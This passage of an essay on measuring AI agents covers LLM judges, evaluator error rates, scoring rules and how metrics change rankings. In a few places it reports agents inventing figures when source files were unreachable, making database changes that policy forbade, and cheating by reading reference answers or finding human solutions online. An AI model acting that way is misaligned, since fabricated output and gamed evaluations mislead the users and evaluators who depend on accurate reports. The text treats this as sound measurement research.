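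The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of runs but agreed with native scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 929 (92.3%) of the 1,007 runs that native scoring failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 runs that native scoring passed.

To find out which evaluator was wrong, Im and a colleague separately labelled 120 runs without seeing any evaluator's verdict, then resolved their disagreements. They judged whether the agent handled the task correctly, complied with the policy, and was right to change the database or leave it alone. After weighting the labels to represent all 2,160 runs, they estimated that the agent handled the task correctly in 56.8% of them.

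Im reports false passes and false fails as shares of all runs. Dividing them by the shares of incorrect and correct runs gives the rates needed here:

| Evaluator | *s* | *f* | *s* − *f* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native scoring | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Boundary evaluator | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
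| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.04 |

With the original judge, a 20-point gap between two agents would appear as less than one point. Correcting its scores wouldn't help much. It passed 95.6% of all runs, which the formula corrects to about 73%, still far from 56.8%. Each extra point in the observed pass rate would move the corrected rate by 22 points. The same correction changes native scoring's 53.4% to 58.0%. This shows how much more stable the correction is with a better evaluator, although it isn't an independent test because the error rates come from the same labels.

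Native scoring failed about a fifth of the runs that the people considered correct, and these runs made up roughly a quarter of all its fails. So in some of the runs behind the 92.3% figure, the judge was right to disagree with native scoring.

The judge did worst on forbidden changes. In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent changed the database when it should have refused, for example by cancelling a reservation against the policy. The conversation could still be polite, and the judge passed all 11 runs, whether or not it had the policy. Native scoring and the boundary evaluator caught all of them. But the boundary evaluator can't tell whether a change has the right content, and it missed 25 runs where the agent was supposed to change something but got the content or timing wrong.

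A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped somewhat. It passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 fully correct runs.

These rates are rough because they come from 120 runs, two annotators from the same company, and judges from a single provider. The 95% interval for the original judge's agreement with the human labels is 48% to 69%. The study still gives a good reason not to treat consistency as accuracy. This judge would have given the same verdict if asked again, so a majority vote over repeated calls would hardly have helped.

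### Testing evaluators with deliberate errors

Unlike LLM judges, programs aren't swayed by polite conversation, but they can miss anything they weren't written to check. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, tested this on office work such as financial memos and spreadsheets. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes 603 evaluators that coding models wrote. Each gave full marks to its reference answer, which is a common test before use.

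They then took 38 of the tasks and changed the most important number in each finished document to a wrong one. None of the 38 evaluators failed its document, and 25 gave full marks. The other 13 marked the relevant item as wrong, but because the total was a weighted average, it fell by only 0.4–10.7%.

These two groups need different repairs. For the 13 documents, the verdict was right but the aggregation rule hid it, so a full-completion rule would have failed all 13. For the 25, no aggregation rule could have helped, because there was no failed verdict to count. Shi and colleagues recommend testing every evaluator on deliberately damaged work, and failing the whole document if a key number is wrong. Checking that a reference answer gets full marks shows only whether the evaluator wrongly fails that answer, and can't reveal false passes.

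Their LLM judge scored three identical copies of one output 0, 0.125 and 0.175. It also gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5 because the software that prepared the file had left out the charts. After they added a model that could process the images, the score rose to 0.98.

### Evaluators for long rubrics

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested four rubric evaluators built on language models, using 24 investment-banking tasks with a total of 2,464 criteria. Two bankers independently judged every criterion and agreed on 92.1% of them, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. By the final labels, the agents had met 66.3% of the criteria.

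The evaluators differ mainly in the evidence they use. AutoRubric reads the log of the agent's actions but not the finished files. Archipelago, released with APEX-Agents, uses text extracted from the files. Agent-as-a-Judge follows a planned sequence of steps to locate and read the files. Gandalf, which Dücker and colleagues built themselves, is an agent that decides which files to open and which calculations to run. With Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model, the error rates were 11.1% for AutoRubric, 10.3% for Archipelago, 18.5% for Agent-as-a-Judge and 9.2% for Gandalf.

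An overall error rate doesn't distinguish criteria wrongly marked as met from those wrongly marked as unmet. Gandalf's counts give *s* = 0.93 and *f* = 0.14. The agents actually met 66.3% of the criteria, and at that level the two kinds of error nearly cancel, so Gandalf reports 66.4%. But with the same rates, it would report about 85% for an agent that met 90% of the criteria, and 38% for one that met 30%.

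Changing Gandalf's underlying model to GPT-6.1 Sol had little effect on overall accuracy but made the evaluator much stricter (*s* = 0.84, *f* = 0.03). The score for the same files would then be 56.4%. A reader who saw only the two scores could easily conclude that one agent was ten points better than another.

These rates are also far from good enough for measuring full completion, which requires every criterion to be marked as met. The banking tasks have a median of 104 criteria. With that many criteria, *s* = 0.93 and independent errors, fewer than one in a thousand finished tasks would be counted as complete.

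Error rates don't carry over well from one kind of work to another, either. On a second set of tasks, managing people's calendars and messages, Archipelago's *s* fell from 0.90 to 0.50, so it marked as failed half of the criteria that the agents had met. Gandalf's *s* on the same tasks was 0.96. Labels from the banking tasks would have been useless for correcting Archipelago's scores on the second set.

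Better checking can be expensive. Producing the 24 pieces of banking work cost $14.36 in model calls. Grading them once cost $9.81 with Gandalf and $80.92 with AutoRubric, which sent the whole log again for every criterion. Published costs per run normally exclude grading, which is reasonable because a buyer of the agent doesn't pay for the benchmark's evaluator.

Some studies publish only an agreement rate, which isn't enough to correct a score. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared automatically written evaluators with human judgments on 400 runs and found 84.0% agreement. Many of the disagreements arose because the evaluators had incomplete information about the application's state or covered only some of the requirements. With 84% agreement and a true success rate of 50%, the observed success rate could be anywhere from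 34% (if all the errors were false fails) to 66% (if all were false passes).

### When evaluators measure different things

The argument so far assumes that a correct verdict exists, but two evaluators can also disagree because they measure different things, without either being wrong. Im interprets the tau2-bench results this way. Native scoring checks the final database, while the judge reads the conversation, and a customer might reasonably care about both.

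The objection is right about raw disagreement. The 92.3% figure doesn't show that the judge was wrong 929 times, and the human labels suggest that it was sometimes right. Some tasks also have two equally good answers. BIRD, a benchmark that Zhu and colleagues assessed, includes a task to find details of the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, one correct database query returns all of them and another returns only one, so an evaluator that compares results exactly will fail one of the two.

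But the tau2-bench judge did poorly even allowing for this objection. Im's labels covered three different properties, and on each one the judge agreed with the human labels about as often as a rule that passes every run would. The judge agreed on 58.4% of runs for task correctness, 67.2% for policy compliance and 57.5% for whether the agent was right to change the database, compared with 56.8%, 68.8% and 55.6% for the rule. The judge may have been measuring how well the conversation went, but anyone who used it to measure whether the agent did the job would have been badly misled.

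It therefore makes sense to define the requirement first and measure error rates against that definition. If an agent issues a refund but is rude to the customer, an evaluator that ignores tone will pass it, and that is a false pass only if the requirement includes a polite explanation as well as the refund.

Checking an evaluator is much harder when people can't agree on whether a requirement was met. For policy compliance, Im and the second annotator first agreed on 65.0% of runs. After they met to settle the criteria and judged the runs again, they agreed on 74.2%. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was still only 0.31. They resolved the remaining cases by discussion, and none of the four main evaluators matched the resulting labels better than passing every run would have. Some of those mismatches may be evaluator errors, and some may come from the policy itself. More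 labels of the same kind wouldn't separate the two, so it's probably better to rewrite the requirement until two people applying it get the same answer.

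## The case that deciding and aggregating cannot be fully separated

In some benchmarks, the scoring rules change verdicts after the evaluators have made them, or the judges decide one requirement differently because of what else is on the list. These benchmarks don't fit the separation of evaluators from metrics, which assumes that the evaluators finish first and a formula then adds up their verdicts.

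### Crediting an earlier check

In Milsom's Year-End Tax Summary task, the agent must produce a spreadsheet of a client's income, gains and dividends. The task has four checks worth one point each. The first is for evidence in the log that the agent opened the three source files in the client's folder. The others cover the totals, the report's location and its exact format.

Milsom also put copies of the source files in the agent's own workspace. If an agent reads those copies and writes a perfect report, the log may show no visit to the client's folder, so the access check, which comes first, fails. The scoring rule `bonus_for_completing_final` is meant for cases like this, and credits that check if the final file is fully correct.

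| | Before the rule | After the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source files opened | 0 | 1 |
| Totals right | 1 | 1 |
| Report in the right place | 1 | 1 |
| Format exact | 1 | 1 |
| Point share | 75% | 100% |
| Full completion | 0 | 1 |

Over the whole suite, that change adds 2 percentage points to the pooled point share (1 point of 49) and 8 to the completion rate (1 task of 12). Milsom doesn't publish scores without the rule, so it isn't clear how often the rule made a difference.

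The rule is doing an evaluator's job here. An agent could hardly guess the correct totals, so they are good evidence that it read the files, and weighing evidence is how an evaluator reaches a verdict. But the rule can also be written as a formula. If *v*₁ to *v*₄ are the original verdicts, full completion becomes

max(*v*₁, *v*₂*v*₃*v*₄) × *v*₂ × *v*₃ × *v*₄ = *v*₂ × *v*₃ × *v*₄

The access check no longer affects whether a task counts as complete, though it can still add a point for an unfinished report. That is probably fine for a client who only wants the report, but less so for a firm that has to show an auditor where the numbers came from.

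What triggers the credit also matters. Agents in Milsom's tests sometimes invented data when they couldn't reach the real files. An agent that puts invented figures in a correctly formatted report passes only the last two checks and gets 50%. If passing the format check were enough to trigger the credit, the agent would get 75%, including a point for opening the files, even though it never opened them. Milsom prevents this by giving the credit only when the whole file is correct.

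The best defence of the distinction is that this rule uses only the four verdicts, so it is an aggregation rule with an unusual formula. On this view, the rule causes no problem as long as the benchmark keeps the original fail on record. If the benchmark stores only the credited verdict, nobody can undo the rule or find out how often the access check was wrong.

### Gates and caps

With ordinary weights, meeting a requirement adds the same amount to the score whatever happens to the others. Some benchmarks deliberately give this up.

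Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, test agents on 120 PowerPoint tasks. They divide the criteria into critical ones, which are the core of the task, and non-critical ones, such as consistent formatting or leaving the other slides alone. If *C* is the average score on the critical criteria and *N* the average on the non-critical ones, then

score = max(0, *C* − 0.3 × (1 − *N*))

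The 0.3 is easy to misread as the weight of the critical criteria. It is actually the most that failures on the non-critical ones can take away. (The criteria form a tree, and the formula applies at every branch that has both kinds.)

Gandhi and colleagues adapted this rule from a much harsher one in Mind2Web 2, a benchmark of web research tasks. In Mind2Web 2, the score is zero if any critical criterion fails, and otherwise it is the average of the non-critical ones. The table compares the two rules for a task with four critical and two non-critical criteria, all weighted equally.

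| Criteria met | Equal weights | PPT-Eval | Mind2Web 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 critical, 2 non-critical | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 critical, 0 non-critical | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 critical, 2 non-critical | 83% | 75% | 0% |
| 4 critical, 1 non-critical | 83% | 85% | 50% |

The first row could describe a file that the agent never touched, since such a file has no unwanted changes. PPT-Eval gives it no points, which avoids the problem that MBABench-2.0 has with untouched workbooks. But the value of a criterion now depends on the other criteria. Meeting one more non-critical criterion adds 15 points in the last row and 10 in the second.

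The PPT-Eval scores agreed fairly well with human rankings of attempts at 30 of the tasks (a Kendall's tau of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match). But this comparison tested the checks and the formula together, so it doesn't show how good either one is alone.

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, use a cap. Their tool, AgentPex, extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has LLM judges score the agent's log from 0 to 100 on several aspects, such as whether it followed the required workflow. The overall score is

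min(lowest critical score, weighted average of all scores)

where critical scores have a weight of 3, important ones 2 and low-priority ones 1. In one run, an airline agent correctly cancelled a customer's duplicate bookings. A judge gave it 85 for style because of four subjective or overly polite phrases. Style falls under a critical heading, so the whole run got 85.

One of the weights even depends on the verdict it applies to. The score for the predicted final state normally has low priority, but becomes critical when AgentPex detects a failed outcome, such as a booking that the agent should have refused. Suppose two critical judges each give 90, two important ones give 100, and the final-state judge gives 20. At low priority, the result would be

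(3 × 90 + 3 × 90 + 2 × 100 + 2 × 100 + 1 × 20) / 11 = 87

After the promotion, the average is 77 and the cap brings the overall score down to 20.

In *HEPTABENCH* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing agents on particle physics, the author of each task chooses which stages depend on which. Failing a "gating" stage removes the credit for every later stage:

score = Σ(*w* × *c* × *g*) / Σ*w*

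Here *w* is the weight of a stage, *c* is its credit from 0 to 1, and *g* is 1 if all the earlier gates passed and 0 otherwise. In one task, the agent predicts how many decays of a hypothetical particle a detector would record. The only gate requires valid output files. The stage that checks the particle's decay widths and lifetime counts for 10% of the score, so an agent that reports them wrongly but gets everything else right scores 90%. If that stage were a gate at the start, the same agent would score zero.

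These formulas use only the scores and verdicts. Calling a requirement "critical" is a claim about the task, and so is giving it a weight of 3. I therefore think gates and caps threaten the distinction between deciding and aggregating no more than weights do.

Overlapping requirements are a bigger problem. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an instruction that forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. AgentPex may file this under both output rules and workflow rules, and one mistake would then lower two scores. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone that both deductions have the same cause, so removing the duplicate also requires the judges' reasons.

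### Judging criteria together

An LLM judge can check each criterion in a separate call or check the whole list in one. A single call is cheaper, but the judge then writes its verdicts one after another, and the other criteria and its own earlier comments can influence each verdict.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (August 2026) measures how much this matters. Qwen3-32B, an open model, graded medical answers from the HealthBench benchmark both ways, with up to ten criteria per answer. The two methods gave the same verdict on 88.7% of the criteria, but they matched on every criterion for only 36% of the answers. Randomness can't explain much of this, because the judges' verdicts stayed the same at least 98% of the time when the same grading was repeated.

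If each answer had ten criteria and verdicts changed independently, about 30% of answers (0.887¹⁰) would keep all their verdicts. That is close to 36%, so the changes are probably spread over most of the answers. This is a problem for full completion, where one changed verdict can decide whether a task counts as complete.

The order of the criteria also affects the scores. On a set of science questions with scores from 0 to 4, Qwen3-14B gave only 26% of answers the same score on every criterion after the criteria were shuffled. When irrelevant criteria from other conversations were added, Qwen3-32B kept all its scores for 20% of answers. The average difference between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores rose from 0.20 with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

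This is a more serious challenge than gates and caps. Suppose a designer drops a criterion as redundant. Recalculating the score from the stored verdicts takes seconds, but the judge might have given different verdicts on the remaining criteria if it had seen the shorter list. Splitting a requirement into three has the same problem, because it can change the verdicts on neighbouring requirements as well as the weights.

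The obvious remedy is to judge each criterion in a separate call, so that no verdict can depend on the other criteria. This costs more because every call has to include the agent's work again, which is why AutoRubric was so expensive.

Separate verdicts are also not clearly more accurate. The study used GPT-4.1 as a reference judge on HealthBench. Qwen3-32B's verdicts matched GPT-4.1's slightly more often when it judged criteria separately (83.0% against 81.5%), but Qwen3-8B's matched more often when it judged them together (77.3% against 72.9%). The study acknowledges that related criteria may sometimes give a judge useful context.

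The paper's remedy is to train judges to give the same verdicts when they judge requirements together as when they judge them separately. On the science questions, this raised the share of answers with identical scores from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B, though it didn't raise Qwen3-32B's 36% on HealthBench. These results all come from fairly small models grading chat answers, and I don't know how large the effect is for the best current models grading agents' work. Still, it seems wise to treat the list of requirements and its order as part of the evaluator, and to record both.

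### Tests against review

If items on a list can interfere with each other, an evaluator might drop the list and ask a person whether the work is usable. The best evidence for doing this comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. For METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each.

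The agent's code passed all the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found none ready to merge into the project. Four of them had passed the tests, but METR estimated that these still needed an average of 26 minutes of human work.

METR's reviewers gave each submission a pass or fail on core functionality, test coverage, documentation, formatting and other code quality, and counted it as ready only if it passed all five. This is full completion with a person as the evaluator. The study shows that the developers' tests covered too few of the requirements, not that a sum of verdicts can never replace an overall judgement.

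This reply isn't quite complete, because the item "other code quality" covered anything else that would probably stop the project from accepting the code, which makes it an overall judgement. However, the result doesn't depend on that item. All 11 submissions that failed the tests had faults in core functionality, and all four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, so two of the five items are enough to reject all 15.

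Four is a very small number, the model is old, and these projects have unusually high standards. But the catch-all is a good idea because it lets a reviewer reject work for a reason nobody thought to list, while the other verdicts still show what went wrong.

### Which runs count

A success rate also needs a denominator, and somebody has to decide what to do with runs that broke.

UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains how Inspect handles them. A wrong answer counts as zero, and so does a missing one, such as an empty reply or a refusal. If the scoring program crashes, or an LLM judge's reply contains no readable grade, Inspect leaves the sample out of the metric. With one correct answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable grade, the accuracy is therefore 1/2. (This assumes that the user has told Inspect to continue after errors, since by default it stops at the first one.)

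Suppose the third sample had instead hit an error while the agent was still working. With the `score_on_error` option, Inspect would score whatever the agent had done by then. If that work was wrong, the accuracy would be 1/3. Counting both problem samples as failures would lower it to 1/4.

So unreadable output counts against the agent if the agent wrote it, but not if the judge did. This is fair to the agent, but it can also inflate the agent's score. If the judge's grades are mostly unreadable on long and difficult tasks, those are the tasks left out of the score. With 60 passes, 30 fails and 10 unreadable grades, Inspect would report 67%, while the true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 70%.

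Inspect records how many samples went unscored, which lets a reader work out this range. But it counts them after combining repeated runs, so by default a task with one pass and one unscored run gets a single score of 1 and isn't counted as unscored.

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates how a run ended from whether its result was right. It counts a run as valid if the agent stopped normally and handed over something the evaluator could use. The study ran several models in four agent harnesses on six benchmarks, and compared each benchmark's own score with a second score that counts invalid runs as zero.

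A valid handoff says very little about the quality of the work. On ClawMark's office tasks, Kimi K2.7 in the Codex CLI harness ended every run properly and scored 12.0. In another harness, DeepAgents, only 53.3% of its runs were valid, but it scored 58.7, and 17.4 of those points came from invalid runs. The DeepAgents score depends heavily on what happens to those runs:

| Treatment of invalid runs | Score |
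| --- | --- |
| Keep whatever they earned | 58.7 |
| Count them as zero | 41.2 |
| Leave them out | 77.4 |

Leaving them out is the worst choice for comparing agents, because an agent can then improve its score by crashing on hard tasks.

Counting invalid runs as zero lowered the score in 35 of 72 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. For example, MiniMax M3 attempted 45 software repairs four times each. It succeeded in 56 attempts with DeepAgents and 55 with Codex CLI, but ten of the DeepAgents successes were invalid. Counting those as zero leaves 46 successes with DeepAgents and 55 with Codex CLI.

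Whether those ten repairs count as successes depends on the requirements. Someone who can open the folder and use the code would count them, but an automated system that waits for a proper handoff might never receive it. Zhang and colleagues sensibly give the handoff its own verdict, so readers can use either score.

Cheating raises the same issue. METR left out runs in which the agent had found the original human solution online. Menzo and colleagues give zero to runs flagged for trying to read the reference answers. With 50 honest passes, 30 honest fails and 20 cheating runs, the pass rate is 62.5% (50/80) under METR's approach and 50% (50/100) under Menzo and colleagues'. Menzo and colleagues also keep the original grade and the evidence for the flag, so anyone who thinks a flag was a mistake can reverse it.

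### Is storing the verdicts enough?

I think deciding and aggregating can be separated for rewritten verdicts, gates and caps. To do this, an Inspect version of the benchmark by Xu and colleagues only has to log whether the agent completed each task and the share of checkpoints it passed as separate values, along with the details of each checkpoint. Menzo and colleagues also keep the agent's files, so they can correct a faulty check and regrade the old work without rerunning the model.

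But the same version of TheAgentCompany also checks after each submission whether the agent passed every checkpoint, and uses the result to decide whether the agent should try again. An agent that passes four checkpoints out of five may therefore get another attempt, whereas it would have stopped under a rule that accepted 80%. Because the aggregation rule affects the agent's work, the stored verdicts are not enough to determine what the agent would have done under another rule, and it has to be run again.

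Joint judging has a similar effect on verdicts, but the remedy in that case is to run the judge again. These cases limit how far we can rely on the distinction between deciding and adding up, but they don't refute it. A benchmark should store its raw verdicts, and a status for every run, before it applies any rule. Recalculating a score from these records is safe only if the new rule would not have changed the agent's work or the verdicts.

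## Does the choice of metric change which agent ranks first?

The choice of metric can change which agent ranks first, even if every verdict is correct. Suppose a benchmark has four tasks, each with five requirements worth one point. Agent A completes two tasks and meets none of the requirements on the other two. Agent B meets four of the five requirements on every task. Agent A ranks first if the metric counts completed tasks, with two to Agent B's zero, but Agent B ranks first if it counts points, with 16 to Agent A's 10.

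| Metric | Agent A | Agent B | First |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full completion | 2/4 = 50% | 0/4 = 0% | A |
| Point share | 10/20 = 50% | 16/20 = 80% | B |
| Half completion, half point share | 50% | 40% | A |
| Task passes with at least 80% of its points | 50% | 100% | B |

The third row is TheAgentCompany's partial score, which weights completion and points equally. A ranks first because of that weighting. If completion gets a share *c* of the score and points get the rest, A scores 50% whatever *c* is, while B scores 80% × (1 − *c*), so B is ahead whenever *c* is below 37.5%. The last row is even more sensitive, since raising the threshold from 80% to 81% lowers B's score from 100% to 0%.

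None of these metrics is wrong, because the better agent depends on the client. Agent A suits a client who needs finished work. A client who will repair the work is better off with agent B, which leaves four requirements to fix, while agent A leaves ten.

### When the order can't change

A and B can swap places because each passes something that the other fails. Full completion, a point share, a threshold and a gate never lower a score for an extra pass, so an agent that passes everything the other does and more can tie with it but can't rank below it. Real agents rarely fit this pattern exactly, but the closer they come to it, the harder it is to reverse their order by changing the metric.

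Likewise, if one agent has a higher average than another in every category of requirements, it ranks higher however the categories are weighted.

In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), three research agents each attempted 70 consulting tasks. Every answer went through about 15 pass-or-fail checks, and a former consultant marked it from 0 to 3 on five criteria. The combined score weights the checks and the marks equally, but drops to zero if the answer got a zero on any criterion.

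| | o3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks passed | 60.2% | 58.2% | 48.6% |
| Average mark out of 3 | 1.89 | 1.68 | 1.55 |
| Combined score | 61.4 | 52.6 | 38.5 |
| Combined score without the zero rule | 61.5 | 57.2 | 50.2 |
| Answers accepted, of 70 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Tasks with the best combined score | 24.8 | 26.3 | 18.8 |

Asthana and colleagues tried four other sets of weights, and none changed the order. A few passages in the paper state the reverse order, but the scores in its tables put o3 first. The stable order is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Without the zero rule, no weights could have changed it, because o3 has the highest average on both the checks and the marks and Claude has the lowest on both.

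The zero rule affected the scores much more than the weights did. The other weightings changed each agent's score by less than 1.5 points, whereas removing the zero rule raised Claude's score by 11.7 points and halved the gap between Claude and o3.

Other rules did change the order. Claude and Gemini tied when an answer was accepted only if it had an average mark of at least 2.5, no zeros and at least 80% of its checks passed. Gemini came first on the share of answers that passed every check (14.3%) and on the number of tasks where it had the best combined score, with ties split between the agents. Counting wins ignores the margin, so a very poor answer loses an agent many points but at most one win. Gemini got at least one zero on 30% of its answers, compared with 10% for o3.

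Two agents can also rank differently under different metrics because their failures are spread differently across tasks. Suppose each task has five requirements that all depend on a program starting. Agent C's program crashes in 20% of runs, failing all five requirements, and passes all five in the rest. Agent D's program always starts, but it fails each requirement independently 15% of the time. D has the higher point share (85% against 80%), but C completes more tasks (80% against 0.85⁵ = 44%).

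The ranking cannot change if one agent's lead in point share is large enough, because point share limits completion rate. If each task has five requirements, an agent that passes 98% of requirements must complete at least 90% of tasks. An agent with a point share below 90% must complete fewer than 90% of tasks, so it cannot overtake the first. If each task has 60 requirements, an agent could pass 98% of requirements without completing any task.

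### Reweighting the verdicts on ten research agents

In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents that search the web and write financial reports in Chinese. The requirements come from questions that human analysts tend to address in their own reports. A question is "consensus" if most of the analysts' reports on that kind of subject cover it, and "differentiating" otherwise. Each differentiating question normally counts twice as much as a consensus question.

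Wang and colleagues then kept one judge's verdicts fixed and changed the weights. They compared each new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of agents in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten agents make 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.96 means one pair switched order.

| Weights (consensus : differentiating) | Kendall's tau | Pairs reversed | First |
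| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 : 1 | 0.96 | 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 1 : 3 | 0.96 | 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.73 | 6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| More weight for questions that fewer analysts cover | 0.91 | 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| More weight for questions that more analysts cover | 0.78 | 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Differentiating questions only | 0.87 | 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Consensus questions only | 0.60 | 9 | GLM-5.3 |

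Claude leads GLM by 54.2 to 51.1 on differentiating questions and trails by 67.1 to 67.4 on consensus questions. Given the number of questions of each kind, GLM would overtake Claude only if a consensus question counted very roughly nine times as much as a differentiating one. Few designers would choose such weights by accident, but dropping the differentiating questions altogether would also put GLM first.

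Further down the ranking, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro moved much more because its performance is uneven across the two kinds of question. It is seventh overall but second on consensus questions, and it accounts for five of the nine reversed pairs in the last row. The bottom three agents trail the other seven on both kinds, so no weighting could move them out of the bottom three.

Leaving a requirement off the list is the same as giving it a weight of zero. When Wang and colleagues kept only the questions covered by one randomly chosen analyst's report for each type of research, the top-ranked agent changed in 24% of 200 draws. When they kept the same number of questions but chose them at random, it changed in only 7%. With three reports per type, it never changed. Basing a list of requirements on a single expert's answer therefore seems risky.

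A separate question is whether elaborate weights make a score more accurate. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, tested this on pairs of chat answers, by counting how often the answer with the higher score was the one that people preferred. They combined the same verdicts in four ways:

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy with DeepSeek V4 Flash as judge | Accuracy with Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
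| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat list, weighted by importance | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Flat list with an extra weighting scheme | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Hierarchy of criteria | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| Hierarchy with the extra weighting scheme | 72.5% | 71.3% |

Neither the hierarchy nor the extra weighting gave a consistent gain. The four rules may still have chosen different answers. Two rules that are each right on 73% of the pairs could disagree on up to 54% of them, if they were never wrong on the same pair. The experiment also compares individual answers, so it provides little evidence about the ranking of agents over a whole benchmark.

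### Full completion against partial credit

Switching between full completion and partial credit is a bigger change than adjusting weights. It changes scores a lot but often barely changes the ranking. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collected 923,158 records from 30 agent benchmarks and rescored stored verdicts both ways. On Harvey's legal tasks, full completion gave 0.17% and partial credit gave 29.27%. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which equals 1 when they are identical, was still 0.975. The collection includes only five agents for that benchmark, and a single tie between two of them would produce exactly this value, so probably no pair changed places.

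The correlation was 1.000 for the seven agents on tau2-bench and 0.986 for the 18 on TheAgentCompany. TheAgentCompany's agents vary widely in ability, so their order is less likely to change. The top agents can also swap places even when the correlation over the whole list is high, and most readers care about the top of the list.

The gap between two agents can look quite different even when their order stays the same. Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026), in *iOSWorld*, had agents carry out 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone, with an average of 8.4 criteria per task. When the agents received a text description of the screen as well as screenshots, these were the results for the best and worst models:

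| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of criteria met | 81% | 29% | 52 points | 2.8 |
| Tasks passed | 51.9% | 10.5% | 41 points | 4.9 |

Opus leads by more points on the first metric and by a larger ratio on the second. The pass rate comes from a separate overall judgment of each run, but it was within about 2.3 points of the share of tasks with every criterion met. The difference between 81% and 51.9% therefore comes almost entirely from the aggregation rule.

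### Thresholds

A threshold is a compromise between requiring full completion and giving partial credit, but additional conditions can make it stricter than the percentage alone. *JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on building web applications. A task is "core" if it has criteria that are essential to what the user wants to do. A core task passes if the agent meets all of these mandatory criteria and at least 80% of the task's criteria overall. The application succeeds only if it runs and every core task passes.

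One personal-finance application shows the problem with relying on the average score. When a user tried to transfer −5 dollars, the application silently removed the minus sign and offered to send $5. It also failed to update the budget after a valid transfer. It failed under the stricter rule but still averaged 90.5% across its seven tasks, because each fault took away only a third of the points on one task.

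Qiao and colleagues tried three thresholds on 30 of the problems:

| Threshold | Average success rate of five models | Gap between best and worst model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 58.2% | 17.8 points |
| 80% | 50.9% | 18.9 points |
| 90% | 44.9% | 21.1 points |

Raising the threshold from 75% to 80% of a task's criteria lowered the average more than raising it from 80% to 90%, because each task has only a few criteria. With four criteria, a 75% threshold allows one miss and an 80% threshold allows none. At 80%, about 87% of the core tasks already required every criterion to be met, so the rule was close to requiring full completion. Qiao and colleagues don't publish the ranking at each threshold, so it isn't clear whether any models changed places.

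The leader did change between metrics on the other 70 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average task score, 90.5% against 89.6% for Qwen3.8 Max, but Qwen had the highest success rate, 57.6% against 55.7%. Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage was in visual quality, where it scored 83.1% and Qwen scored 73.9%. Comparisons of how attractive two applications look count toward the average task score but never toward success. Without the visual-quality tasks, and with the remaining tasks weighted equally, Qwen also leads on average task score, by about 0.8 points. So the reversal depends at least as much on which requirements count as on how the benchmark adds them up.

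### When a few tasks dominate the score

Rankings are less stable when the aggregation rule lets a few very bad results outweigh everything else. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, examined benchmarks where agents make existing software run faster. One of them, SWE-fficiency, has 498 tasks, but its scoring rule gave the ten worst tasks between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in an agent's score. When Chen and colleagues limited the penalty for a very bad result, six of the eight agents changed rank, and the order reversed in 8 of the 28 pairs of agents.

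Using a harmonic mean can change which agent ranks first. Suppose agent E matches the reference speed-up on nine tasks but achieves 5% of it on the tenth, while agent F achieves 80% of it on all ten.

| Rule | Agent E | Agent F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary mean | 90.5% | 80% |
| Harmonic mean | 10 / (9 + 1/0.05) = 34.5% | 80% |
| Harmonic mean, no task below 50% | 10 / (9 + 1/0.5) = 90.9% | 80% |

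With the plain harmonic mean, one bad task moves E from first place to a distant second. A user may want this if a very slow program is a disaster, but the designer should choose it deliberately.

SWE-fficiency's official ranking also disagreed with that of GSO, a similar benchmark, on 9 of the 28 pairs. Applying a pass-or-fail rule like GSO's to SWE-fficiency's results raised the Spearman correlation between the rankings from 0.45 to 0.76. The difference in scoring rules therefore caused much of the disagreement, though the two benchmarks also have different tasks.

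### Real reversals and noise

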